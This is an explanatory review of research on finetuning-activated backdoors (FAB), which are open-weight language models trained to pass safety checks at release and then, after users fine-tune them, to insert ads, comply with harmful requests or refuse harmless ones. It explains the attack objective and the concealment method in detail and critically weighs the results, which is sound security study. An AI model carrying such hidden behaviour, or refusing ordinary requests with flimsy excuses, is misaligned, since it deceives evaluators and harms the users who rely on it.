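# Finetuning-activated backdoors: open-weight models that turn malicious only after users fine-tune them

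## How weights can be trained to misbehave only after fine-tuning

A finetuning-activated backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a language model so that it stays hidden until another person trains the model further. A user who adapts the downloaded model with harmless data can end up with one that slips advertising into its answers or complies with requests it used to refuse. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and two colleagues (2026), all at ETH Zurich, built such models with a method called FAB, which they tested on small models of up to 3 billion parameters.

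### Open weights and ordinary backdoors

A language model computes its answers using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. At each training step, a program measures how far the model's output is from the desired output (the loss), works out which way to change each weight to reduce the loss (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. Users usually do this further training by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset of their choice, such as medical questions or worked maths problems. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts millions of fine-tuned models.

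People who fine-tune a model generally assume they control the result. They know it may get worse at some things, but they expect any change to come from the data they trained it on.

In an older, conventional backdoor, the attacker trains a model to behave normally on ordinary inputs and to misbehave when the input contains an input trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or image pattern. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, describe a well-known method called BadNets. The attacker stamps a small pattern onto some of the training images, relabels those images as a class of the attacker's choice, and trains as usual. The model then assigns any stamped image to that class. Their example is a face recogniser that identifies anyone with a certain tattoo as Elon Musk. An attacker can backdoor a language model in a similar way, using a rare phrase as the trigger.

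A conventional backdoor is active from the day the model is published, so a defender can make the model misbehave by guessing the trigger, or by reconstructing it through a search for small input changes that flip the output. FAB does not need a trigger phrase. The released model (the compromised model as the attacker publishes it) behaves well on ordinary questions and starts to misbehave on them only after fine-tuning.

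### What the attacker controls

Gloaguen and colleagues assume an attacker who alters an existing model's weights, uploads the result and has no influence after that. The altered model has to do well on safety evaluations and keep respectable benchmark scores, or nobody will download it. A user then fine-tunes it in good faith on their own machine. The attacker sees neither the dataset nor the settings and never needs to contact the fine-tuned model. Inspecting the dataset would not help the user, because every example in it is clean.

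Several other attacks involve fine-tuning, and they are easy to confuse. In data poisoning, the attacker slips malicious examples into the dataset that the user trains on, which leaves evidence in the user's files. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can tamper with: the training data, the weights, small add-on weight files that people share and merge into a model, or a company's fine-tuning service. A FAB attacker tampers only with the weights, and only before release.

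Fine-tuning can also be an obstacle for attackers, because further training on clean data tends to stop a model from responding to a backdoor's trigger. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents P-Trojan, an attack designed to survive this training. It picks trigger words for which learning the backdoor and learning the legitimate task change the model in similar directions, so that clean training keeps reinforcing the backdoor. Attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of test responses that show the planted behaviour. In one comparison, clean fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor's ASR from 100% to 70%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%. But P-Trojan works before fine-tuning as well as after, and it still needs its trigger.

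A backdoor can also be designed to steal the user's fine-tuning data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers a provider who trains a model to recite its training queries when given a special instruction, then publishes it. After someone fine-tunes and deploys the model, the provider must send it that instruction to extract the queries. In realistic settings, this recovered up to 76.3% of the queries in a 5,000-example dataset word for word, and up to 94.9% when the provider knew their opening words.

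Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it, which Li and colleagues call "safety alignment drift". They distinguish backdoors from drift by whether a specific input triggers the behaviour. By that test, most of what FAB produces would count as drift, even though someone planted it deliberately. Any measurement of FAB therefore needs the matching uncompromised model, fine-tuned in the same way, as a baseline.

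### Was it the first?

*Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* was a May 2025 paper by Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, who used FAB to mean "Finetuning-Activated Backdoor". It was later a poster at an ICML workshop. By October 2025 they had renamed the paper *Watch your steps* and changed the meaning of FAB to "Finetuning-activated Adversarial Behaviors". *Watch your steps* was an oral presentation at ICLR 2026. "Adversarial Behaviors" fits better, since "backdoor" suggests a trigger in the input.

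Under both titles, the abstract presents the attack as the first of its kind. The ICLR version adds that nobody had previously studied whether fine-tuning itself could trigger a behaviour planted in the base model. That may well be true for text-generating models, but researchers had studied the question in other areas of machine learning several years earlier.

Yao and colleagues' Latent Backdoor attack (2019) targets image classifiers built through transfer learning, in which a user copies most of a large "teacher" model, attaches a new output layer and trains on local data. The attacker picks a class that the teacher does not yet recognise, such as one politician's face, and adjusts the teacher so that a trigger pattern produces the same internal features as that face. The attacker then removes the class from the output layer so that none of the teacher's outputs can reveal the backdoor.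 If a user later builds a classifier that includes the politician, training links those features to the politician's label, and the classifier then gives that label to images containing the trigger.

The Latent Backdoor works only if the user's data contain the target class and the user leaves the doctored layers frozen. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original tests, the attack's success rate dropped from 99% to 0% when fine-tuning updated all layers.

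Ning, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hibernated Backdoor*, dropped the need for frozen layers. Their image model knows the target class from the start but ignores the trigger. Planting the backdoor takes a repeated cycle:

1. Train on clean images.
2. Adjust the weights so that the gradients from clean images carry as much information as possible about the gradients from images with the trigger.
3. Train the model to label the triggered images correctly, which silences the backdoor.

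When a user later fine-tunes the model on clean data, the weight updates also train the backdoor into it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Ning and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.16% before fine-tuning and 98.22% after fine-tuning on 100 clean images. However, they assumed that the attacker could collect data resembling the user's.

In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, which appeared six months before FAB, Shin and Park (2024) plant an ordinary backdoor in an image classifier, then retrain only some of its layers to suppress it. Later fine-tuning tends to undo the suppression. They formally define the goal as finding a model in which the trigger works after fine-tuning, under the constraint that it does not work before. FAB's goal is nearly the same, but without the input trigger.

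Ning and colleagues and Shin and Park each call their own attack a first, too. *Watch Your Steps* cites neither of them, nor the Latent Backdoor. What is new in FAB is narrower than its abstract suggests, but it is still substantial. It works on models that write text, and once active it needs no trigger, so the attacker never has to reach the user's system. (An attacker can add a trigger. An appendix describes a version in which fine-tuning brings out a keyword-dependent behaviour.)

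Researchers disagree about how much FAB depends on guessing the user's task. Jin and colleagues group it with the image attacks and list it among those that assume the user's task is close to the model's original training. When they adapted it to image encoders, the backdoor often either showed before fine-tuning or failed to appear afterwards. For language models, Gloaguen and colleagues found that rehearsing on a general-purpose dataset worked better than rehearsing on the one the user would later choose, which suggests that FAB does not depend heavily on such similarity.

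### The objective, term by term

The attacker needs one set of weights that behaves well as it stands and badly a short distance away. FAB looks for it by meta-learning, which means training a model for how it will behave after further training, by simulating that training. Write θ for all the weights together. The attacker minimises a weighted sum:

λ₁ · KL(θ, θᵣ) + λ₂ · A(ftₖ(θ)) + λ₃ · A(θ + ε)

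A is the adversarial loss, which is small when the model shows the planted behaviour. The three λs are fixed numbers that set how much each term counts.

**KL(θ, θᵣ)** keeps the released model clean. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (roughly, a word), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This term compares the model under attack with a clean teacher, θᵣ, such as the same model after ordinary instruction training. The comparison uses general text and some examples related to the planted behaviour, so the released model learns to respond even to those as the teacher would. The term also preserves the model's general competence.

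**A(ftₖ(θ))** is the adversarial loss after simulated fine-tuning. To compute it, the attacker copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy for k steps on a public dataset, and measures the loss on the copy. In the advertising case, this is the usual training loss on a set of answers that mention a brand. The attacker then discards the copy and updates only the original weights.

**A(θ + ε)** is the same loss after adding Gaussian noise ε to the weights, scaled to equal size in every layer. The attacker can't simulate every dataset and setting that a user might pick, so the noise stands in for the rest. It requires only one extra loss calculation, while the simulated fine-tuning takes k training steps. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026), which extends FAB to models that operate tools and screens, uses the same objective and gives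 the same reason for the noise.

The rehearsal term is awkward to minimise. The attacker wants to know how to change θ but measures the loss somewhere else, at ftₖ(θ). By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

J(θ)ᵀ · ∇A(ftₖ(θ))

where the Jacobian J records how each weight of the fine-tuned copy would respond to a small change in each original weight. For a model with a billion weights, J has a billion rows and a billion columns. Gloaguen and colleagues borrow a shortcut from earlier meta-learning research and replace J with the identity matrix. In other words, they pretend that moving an original weight slightly moves the same weight in the copy by the same amount and leaves every other weight alone. In practice the attacker computes the gradient at the simulated weights and applies it to the original ones.

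This shortcut is reasonable if fine-tuning does not move the weights far. For a single plain gradient step with learning rate η, the true Jacobian is I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. This is close to I when η is small, but errors can build up over k steps. The paper gives no bound on these errors, and the only evidence for the shortcut is that the attack works.

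### An illustration with one weight

A drastically simplified model with a single weight w illustrates the logic. Let the benign loss be w², so the model behaves perfectly at w = 0. Let the adversarial loss at any weight v be (v − 1)², so the model fully shows the bad behaviour at v = 1. Suppose simulated fine-tuning always adds 1 to the weight.

An attacker who ignored fine-tuning would minimise the sum of the two losses, w² + (w − 1)², and get w = 0.5, a model that is visibly half bad. The FAB attacker instead measures the adversarial loss after fine-tuning has shifted the weight to v = w + 1, where the loss is (w + 1 − 1)² = w². The total is then 2w², which is smallest at w = 0. The released model is harmless there, with an adversarial loss of 1. Fine-tuning moves it to v = 1, where the adversarial loss is 0.

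The shortcut is easy to follow in the same setting. Say training has reached w = 0.4. The simulated weight is 1.4, the adversarial gradient there is 2 × (1.4 − 1) = 0.8, and the attacker subtracts a small multiple of 0.8 from the original 0.4. (In this toy the shortcut happens to be exact, because adding 1 passes any change in w straight through.)

If a user's fine-tuning shifts w by only 0.2, the adversarial loss falls from 1 to 0.64 and the behaviour stays mostly dormant. A shift of −1 would raise the loss to 4. Activation, the appearance of the dormant behaviour, therefore depends on the user's training moving w far enough in something like the rehearsed direction. The toy example makes the attacker's job look too easy, because its harmless point lies exactly one shift away from the harmful one. In a real model, the attacker has to search for weights that have even roughly this property.

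### What each part contributes

Gloaguen and colleagues tested the rehearsal and the noise together and separately on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, using the advertising behaviour. They fine-tuned each version on PubMedQA (medical research questions), CodeAlpaca (programming) and OpenMathInstruct (maths). With both components, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 40.1%, 12.1% and 29.9% respectively. Rehearsal alone gave 11.9%, 6.5% and 14.8%. Noise alone gave 0.2% on all three, and a further test with four different noise strengths did no better.

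The rehearsal is therefore necessary, and adding noise makes it more than three times as effective on the medical data and about twice as effective on the other datasets. It is less clear why noise fails by itself, but presumably fine-tuning moves weights in particular directions that random changes imitate poorly.

The number of rehearsed steps, k, matters a great deal up to a point:

| k | Training time | PubMedQA | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct |
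|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 h 08 min | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1 h 17 min | 0.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 2 h 19 min | 35.3% | 9.5% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 3 h 32 min | 40.1% | 12.1% | 29.9% |
| 100 | 6 h 04 min | 37.3% | 20.3% | 34.0% |

The attack has almost no effect when the attacker rehearses only 5 fine-tuning steps, but most of the effect is present at 25. The paper describes the success rate as rising consistently with k, the number of rehearsed steps. This is nearly true, though the PubMedQA figure falls slightly between 50 and 100. The rehearsal is strikingly short compared with the fine-tuning it anticipates, since the simulated users in these tests trained for 2,000 steps, forty times the 50 that the attacker normally rehearses.

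Each extra rehearsed step adds about three minutes to the whole run, so attacking a model of this size takes an afternoon on one data-centre GPU, the type of processor used to train such models. The larger models needed four GPUs, and the paper gives the computation required for rehearsal as the reason for stopping at 3 billion parameters.

The attacker's training also seems to teach the model the behaviour first and make it dormant only later. After 500 steps of this training, the model mentioned the brand in 11.2% of its responses before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made the mentions rarer. After 1,000 steps, it mentioned the brand in 0.9% of its responses before fine-tuning and 54.9% after fine-tuning on PubMedQA.

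Concealment depends on the KL term, and its weight λ₁ needs care. The test of this used another model, Phi-2, and another behaviour, refusing harmless requests. Each figure for a compromised model averages five separate attacks:

| λ₁ | Before fine-tuning | After CodeAlpaca | After OpenMathInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.8% | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 24.2% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 8.5% | 62.1% |
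| 5 | 10.0% | 3.3% | 22.5% |
| Baseline model | 2.6% | 0.5% | 6.3% |

At a weight of 0.1, the released model refuses almost everything, so the behaviour is not dormant. At 5, the pull towards the clean teacher is so strong that the model barely learns to refuse. Its refusal rate after maths training is still 22.5%, well above the baseline model's 6.3%, although Gloaguen and colleagues write in one place that too large a weight implants no behaviour. Oddly, refusals before fine-tuning rise slightly as the weight grows from 1 to 5, so an attacker cannot make the behaviour stealthier just by increasing the weight. The results are also sensitive in other ways. The paper's main refusal experiment on Phi-2 reached only 21.7% after the same maths training, against 83.4% for the best setting here, and Gloaguen and colleagues do not explain the gap.

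## What the compromised models did before and after fine-tuning

To test FAB, Gloaguen and colleagues built the kind of model an attacker would release, then fine-tuned it as a user might, for 2,000 steps on a public dataset with settings close to the defaults in Hugging Face's training software. They used four datasets in separate runs: Alpaca (general instructions with helpful answers), CodeAlpaca, OpenMathInstruct and PubMedQA. They also fine-tuned a baseline model the same way.

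The researchers planted three behaviours: mentioning a brand, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. For the brand and refusal experiments, they trained Llama-3.2-1B and Microsoft's Phi-2 on Alpaca to follow instructions and used the results as baseline models. For the harmful requests, they needed models that already refused them, so they used Meta's safety-trained versions of Llama-3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They also tested every released model on seven standard benchmarks, including ones for programming, maths and general knowledge.

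### Advertising

The advertising models were supposed to mention McDonald's. After each fine-tuning run, Gloaguen and colleagues gave the model 1,500 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of everyday questions and instructions, and counted the answers that contained "McDonald".

| Compromised model | At release | After Alpaca | After CodeAlpaca | After OpenMathInstruct | After PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
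| Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |

The compromised Phi-2 mentioned the brand in four or five of its 1,500 answers at release, and in about 980 after fine-tuning on maths problems. The baseline Phi-2's rate stayed at 0.0% after the same training, so the mentions did not come from the maths data.

A phrase match is a crude measure of advertising because it counts any mention. Some of the published examples read like product placement. When asked how to get around without a car, a compromised Llama model suggested public transport and added that many restaurants near stations have a McDonald's. But another answer, about the risks of scraping data from websites, put McDonald's in a bad light by using it as an example of a company that might harvest customer feedback without consent.

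The exact percentages also vary more than the table suggests. The paper contains several other tests of essentially the same attack on Llama-3.2-1B, and across all of them the rate ranges from 40.1% to 53.3% after training on PubMedQA and from 26.1% to 42.0% after maths training. The effect is large every time, but small differences between datasets or models may not mean much.

The attack worked poorly on Phi-2 at first, so Gloaguen and colleagues trained the model for longer and added some OpenMathInstruct to the data that keeps the released model clean. The attack therefore reached 65.3% on Phi-2 with training data that overlapped with the user's. The Llama model, which still reached 48.3%, is a better test of an attacker who knows nothing about the user's dataset, because its training included neither OpenMathInstruct nor PubMedQA.

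### Why Alpaca hardly activates the advertising

Fine-tuning on Alpaca left both advertising models almost clean. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset directly opposing the planted behaviour. Alpaca's ordinary questions resemble the Dolly prompts used in the test, and its answers do not repeatedly mention a hamburger chain. Training on it therefore teaches the model to answer everyday questions without the advertising, whereas training on maths problems does not.

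This is plausible, but Alpaca is also the dataset the attacker uses for the simulated fine-tuning. When Gloaguen and colleagues tried other datasets for the simulation, activation was always lowest if the user then trained on the same dataset. With OpenMathInstruct in the simulation, the advertising rate was 14.9% after the user trained on PubMedQA but only 1.1% after OpenMathInstruct. This is surprising for a method that works by rehearsing the user's fine-tuning, and the paper does not explain it. Some of Alpaca's protective effect could come from the attacker and the user training on the same data.

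The experiments with harmful requests help to separate the two explanations. The attacker simulated fine-tuning on Alpaca there too, but Alpaca isn't about refusing harmful requests, so it should conflict much less with the planted behaviour. Fine-tuning on Alpaca activated the behaviour in more than half of the responses, so the overlap can't be enough on its own to keep a behaviour dormant. It may still weaken activation somewhat, since Alpaca produced the lowest rate of the four datasets in those experiments too.

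### Complying with harmful requests

A model that has lost its safeguards in this way is often called "jailbroken". Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards too, a finding that Gloaguen and colleagues credit to Qi and colleagues. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* examines one possible factor, the similarity between the user's data and the model's original safety training data.

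The weakening also makes it harder to recognise malicious fine-tuning. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an auditing agent, an AI system that inspects fine-tuned models for signs of an attack. When its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models, the agent detected 56.2% of malicious ones. The errors occurred partly because the agent found real, unintended vulnerabilities in some harmless models.

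Because of this weakening, the relevant result is the gap between the compromised model and the baseline. To measure it, Gloaguen and colleagues sent both models a set of harmful requests and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade each response from 1 to 5 against a written policy. They counted grades of 4 and 5 as compliance.

| Fine-tuning data | 1B baseline | 1B compromised | 3B baseline | 3B compromised |
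|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (at release) | 13.9% | 14.2% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Alpaca | 10.6% | 51.5% | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| CodeAlpaca | 32.6% | 82.8% | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| OpenMathInstruct | 19.8% | 93.0% | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| PubMedQA | 8.8% | 73.6% | 22.5% | 92.1% |

The baseline columns show how much harm ordinary fine-tuning can do. Training the uncompromised 3B model on programming exercises raised its compliance from 4.4% to 42.7%. But the 1B baseline became slightly safer after training on Alpaca or PubMedQA, although the paper states that fine-tuning any model weakens its safeguards.

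At release, the compromised 3B model complied with 3.1% of the harmful requests, slightly fewer than Meta's original, so a safety test would not have revealed the attack. After maths training it complied with 94.7%, against 24.2% for the baseline. The gap is at least 40 percentage points throughout the table. This is the strongest of the three main results.

Gloaguen and colleagues emphasise that the compromised models complied up to eight times as often as the baseline. That ratio comes from the 1B model fine-tuned on PubMedQA (73.6% against 8.8%), where the baseline was very low. For the 3B model fine-tuned on maths, the ratio is about four, although the gap in percentage points is similar.

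Two details of the set-up limit what these numbers show. First, the grading policy is broad, covering spyware and the misuse of personal data but also gambling, political campaigning and tailored medical advice, and a response can receive a grade of 4 without giving the requester everything they wanted. A rate of 94.7% shows that the model had largely stopped refusing, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the answers were. Second, the attacker's data for keeping the released model clean included material from all four datasets, so the jailbreak experiments never tested fine-tuning on a dataset the attacker hadn't used. The advertising results on Llama suggest that activation does not require this overlap, but nobody knows how far the jailbreak figures would fall without it.

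### Refusing harmless requests

In the third experiment, the attacker wanted a model that refuses ordinary questions with a flimsy excuse. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that this behaviour is hard to activate because most fine-tuning datasets consist of questions with answers, and so train the model to answer. They used the Dolly prompts again, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each response was a refusal. They left out PubMedQA because models trained on it tended to begin with "yes" or "no" whatever the question, which interfered with GPT-4.1's judgments.

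Only maths training had much effect on both models. The compromised Llama-3.2-1B refused 1.8% of the prompts at release and 25.2% after fine-tuning on OpenMathInstruct, against 3.1% for the baseline. The compromised Phi-2 rose from 4.6% to 21.7%, against 6.3% for its baseline. After CodeAlpaca, Phi-2 refused 8.7% and Llama only 0.7%, while both baselines refused about 0.5%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca again activated almost no refusals. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that maths training works best because getting better at maths conflicts less with refusing general questions.

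These are the weakest of the main results, yet Phi-2 reached a refusal rate of 83.4% after the same maths training in the appendix test of the KL term. Gloaguen and colleagues write that all other settings match the main experiment, but none of the four settings in the appendix test reproduces the main experiment's figures. A single unusual run does not explain the 83.4%, because the standard deviation across the five attacked models was only 2.6 points. Until the discrepancy is resolved, it is unclear whether a competent attacker should expect a model to refuse a fifth of harmless questions or most of them.

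### Advertising behind a keyword

FAB can also plant a conventional backdoor that stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the model. In this variant, the attacker wanted the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to mention McDonald's only when the prompt contained the word "sudo".

At release, the model mentioned the brand in only 0.1% of its answers, even with the keyword present. With the keyword, the rate rose to 68.1% after fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca, 49.2% on PubMedQA and 40.1% on OpenMathInstruct. Without the keyword, it never exceeded 0.4%.

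Gloaguen and colleagues describe these rates as similar to those for plain advertising. That is fair for PubMedQA, but after fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca the keyword version was six times as effective (68.1% against 11.3%), so the more selective behaviour was, if anything, easier to activate. It is also harder to find, because a user who tests the fine-tuned model will not see it unless the test prompts include the keyword.

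### Would a downloader notice?

The planted behaviours are very hard to detect at release. Someone would have to know which brand to look for, and then read hundreds of answers to find a single mention.

Benchmark scores are a more promising clue to tampering. Gloaguen and colleagues say the attack has little effect on these scores, and they colour a score green in their tables if it is at least 85% of the baseline's. The three main experiments produced six compromised models with seven scores each. Of these 42 scores, 35 meet the 85% threshold, so the claim is mostly right by that standard.

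Six of the seven failures, however, are on two benchmarks, with four on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, and two on HumanEval, a programming test. The 3B jailbreak model has the most serious losses. It scores 56.4 on GSM8K, against 68.5 for Meta's original, and 42.7 on HumanEval, against 56.7. The HumanEval drop is about a quarter of the original score, which would matter to anyone who wanted the model for programming. The advertising version of Llama-3.2-1B lost half of its GSM8K score, but the baseline solved only 6.9% of the problems. On ARC, a set of science questions, the compromised 3B model scored higher than the original, at 74.7 against 67.9.

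Someone who compared the compromised 3B model with Meta's original would probably notice the drop, but they would have little reason to suspect an attack. Harmless fine-tuning causes drops of this size too, so the model would not stand out on a site with millions of fine-tuned models. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the uncompromised 3B model on CodeAlpaca, its HumanEval score fell from 56.7 to 34.8, a bigger loss than the attack caused.

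It is less clear what users would notice after their own fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that people who test only the task they trained for may miss the planted behaviour and deploy the model. This is likely, since a maths benchmark wouldn't test for planted mentions of hamburgers. But they report benchmark scores after fine-tuning only for the baseline models, so the paper doesn't show whether compromised models learn the user's task noticeably worse, which would be a warning sign.

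The attacker also needs people to choose the compromised model over the original, which they are less likely to do if it looks mediocre. The last variant therefore offers something the original lacks. Gloaguen and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B on a Galician version of Alpaca, choosing Galician because models usually handle it poorly and good public training data exist. They then used the improved model as the clean teacher for an advertising attack. The compromised model scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, against 42% for a baseline without the Galician training. After fine-tuning, it mentioned McDonald's in 92.3% of its answers for PubMedQA, 74.4% for OpenMathInstruct and 7.7% for CodeAlpaca.

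This shows that a compromised model can have a real selling point. The six-point gain presumably comes from the Galician training, but without a score for the clean Galician model, we can't tell how much the attack reduced it. At release, the model mentioned the brand in 1.4% of its answers, more often than the other advertising models. The most likely users of a Galician model would probably fine-tune it on Galician text, which none of the three datasets contains. If their data resembled the Galician Alpaca, it might suppress the advertising, as English Alpaca did in the main experiment.

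## Which fine-tuning choices activate the behaviour

In the main FAB experiments, Gloaguen and colleagues always used the same settings for the user's fine-tuning, though real users often choose others. They let every weight in the model change and used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 5e-5 (0.00005). The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and the learning rate sets how large those changes are.

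### Changing one setting at a time

The researchers tested the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B again, varying the user's fine-tuning settings one at a time, with five runs of each. They left out the Alpaca dataset, which had barely activated the advertising. Some runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. Others replaced the AdamW optimiser with Adafactor or SGD, or added warmup, which starts training at a very low learning rate and raises it gradually.

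| Change to the user's settings | PubMedQA | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (main setting) | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate doubled (1e-4) | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth (1e-5) | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth (5e-6) | 3.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
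| Adafactor | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| SGD | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Warmup, then linear decay | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Warmup, then cosine decay | 17.4% | 1.1% | 11.7% |

Every change weakened the attack on every dataset. The standard deviation across the five runs of each setting was at most 3.8 percentage points, so chance does not explain the large drops.

The learning rate matters most. Low rates presumably fail to activate the behaviour because they don't move the weights far enough, as in the one-weight illustration earlier. Doubling the rate also fails, but the reason is less clear. In the published curves for this setting, advertising stays below 4% throughout training. If the weights had simply passed through the harmful region, the advertising should have appeared early and then faded.

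The SGD result is probably weak evidence, because SGD usually needs a much higher learning rate than AdamW. If the researchers kept the rate at 5e-5, the user's training may hardly have changed the model.

Warmup roughly halves the advertising rate on the medical and maths data and nearly eliminates it on CodeAlpaca, possibly because it shrinks the first training steps, which are the ones the attacker's short rehearsal simulates. The attacker also rehearses with AdamW, which may partly explain the poor results with Adafactor. An attacker who expected LoRA or Adafactor could rehearse with those instead, but Gloaguen and colleagues used the same rehearsal in all their main scenarios.

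### How robust is that?

Gloaguen and colleagues write that the attack "displays strong robustness" to the user's choices, including LoRA and the learning rate. The table doesn't support such a strong claim. Of the 27 results outside the main setting, 6 exceed 10%, 10 lie between 2% and 10%, and 11 are below 2%.

The attack still has some effect in most of the altered settings, though usually at a small fraction of its full strength. The baseline model never mentioned McDonald's after training on these datasets in the main experiment, so even a 3% rate means that fine-tuning has activated some of the planted behaviour. The test covers only advertising on a 1-billion-parameter model. The jailbreak attack was much stronger to begin with and might withstand more variation, but the paper doesn't include this test for it.

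The researchers argue more convincingly elsewhere in the paper that an attack doesn't have to work under every fine-tuning setting. Other groups had used meta-learning to protect models against malicious fine-tuning, but those defences proved brittle when the settings changed. This is a serious flaw in a defence, because an adversary can keep trying settings until one works. An attacker who publishes a compromised model has an easier task, because if thousands of people fine-tune it, the attack can succeed even when only some of them activate the behaviour.

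How many users would activate FAB depends on how people fine-tune in practice. The main setting is close to the defaults in Hugging Face's training software, so users who keep those defaults are the most exposed. LoRA users seem to be safer, and there are probably a lot of them. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues describe the open sharing of LoRA add-ons as commonplace. *Dormant Backdoor*, an AAAI 2026 paper by a different group (Li, Wang and colleagues) about an attack on image models, treats LoRA as the user's default method. Jin and colleagues write that full fine-tuning remains common for image models of moderate size, while lighter methods are growing in importance. None of these sources gives usage figures, so we can't use them to estimate what share of users would activate FAB.

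The LoRA result may also understate the danger. LoRA users often choose a higher learning rate than people who train the whole model. *Dormant Backdoor*, for example, used 2e-4, four times the rate in FAB's main setting. Gloaguen and colleagues do not state the learning rate or the size of the added matrices in their LoRA test. Because they changed one setting at a time, they may never have tested a typical combination of LoRA settings.

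### Where the noise helps

Gloaguen and colleagues repeated the whole stress test on a model attacked without the noise term and found that the noise raised the attack success rate by a factor of about 2.5 on average. They credit the noise with most of FAB's robustness.

The effect varies widely around that average. The noise makes almost no difference with LoRA, where the rates are 8.8%, 0.2% and 3.6% with noise and 7.2%, 0.4% and 3.9% without it. It also makes little difference at the two lower learning rates. Under SGD, an increase from 0.1% to 0.4% counts as a fourfold improvement. In absolute terms, the noise helps most in the main setting, in longer training and with warmup, where the attack already worked to some extent without it.

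The noise helps more clearly when the user trains with a method the attacker did not simulate. FAB simulates only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. After DPO on a public preference dataset, the model attacked with noise included advertising in 12.0% of its answers, compared with 0.8% for the model attacked without noise.

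They then tried distillation, in which a model learns to match a "teacher" model's probabilities for each next word. This gave rates of 8.9% on PubMedQA prompts, 6.7% on CodeAlpaca and 17.0% on OpenMathInstruct. The teacher was Llama-3.2-1B, apparently the clean version, so the compromised model started to advertise while imitating a model that didn't. The maths figure is very unreliable because its standard deviation is 14.7 points.

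### What the attacker should rehearse on

Gloaguen and colleagues got better results by rehearsing on Alpaca than on data like the user's. With Alpaca, the advertising rates ranged from 12.1% to 40.1%. With the specialised datasets, the highest of the nine rates was 14.9%, and the other eight were 7.1% or lower.

They conclude that a general dataset makes the behaviour activate more widely, and that the attacker therefore needs no advance knowledge of the user's data. The evidence supports the claim about advance knowledge well, at least for advertising. The claim about wider activation is less certain because Alpaca was the only general dataset they tried. They also used Alpaca to train the clean teacher to follow instructions, and it made up most of the data that keeps the released model clean. Either use could have given it an advantage over the specialised datasets. Rehearsing on a second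 general dataset would help settle the question.

### Newer and larger language models

In October 2026, another group, Wonjun Lee and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Kyung Hee University, reproduced the attack on newer models. Their paper, *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, is mainly about a defence, but they first had to build compromised models to defend against.

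They used FAB to plant compliance with harmful requests in three language models, then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K maths problems. On 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, compliance rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.0% to 61.5% in Qwen3-4B, and from 0.0% to 82.5% in OLMo-3-7B. They also fine-tuned the clean Qwen3-4B, and its compliance rose from 0.5% to 9.5%, so ordinary weakening of safeguards accounts for only a small part of the effect in that model. The other two models have no such baseline.

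The behaviour also lasted through further training. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the compromised Qwen3-4B on maths, then on PubMedQA, then on CodeAlpaca. Its compliance rose from 61.5% after maths to 64.5% after PubMedQA and 73.0% after CodeAlpaca. A user who builds on someone else's fine-tuned version of a compromised model could therefore inherit an active jailbreak.

This is good evidence that FAB works on models other than those originally tested. It is much weaker evidence that FAB works under different user settings, because Lee and colleagues used the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps as FAB's main experiments. They used a new dataset, GSM8K, for the user's training, but kept the original choice of attack data, which for jailbreaking included other maths problems.

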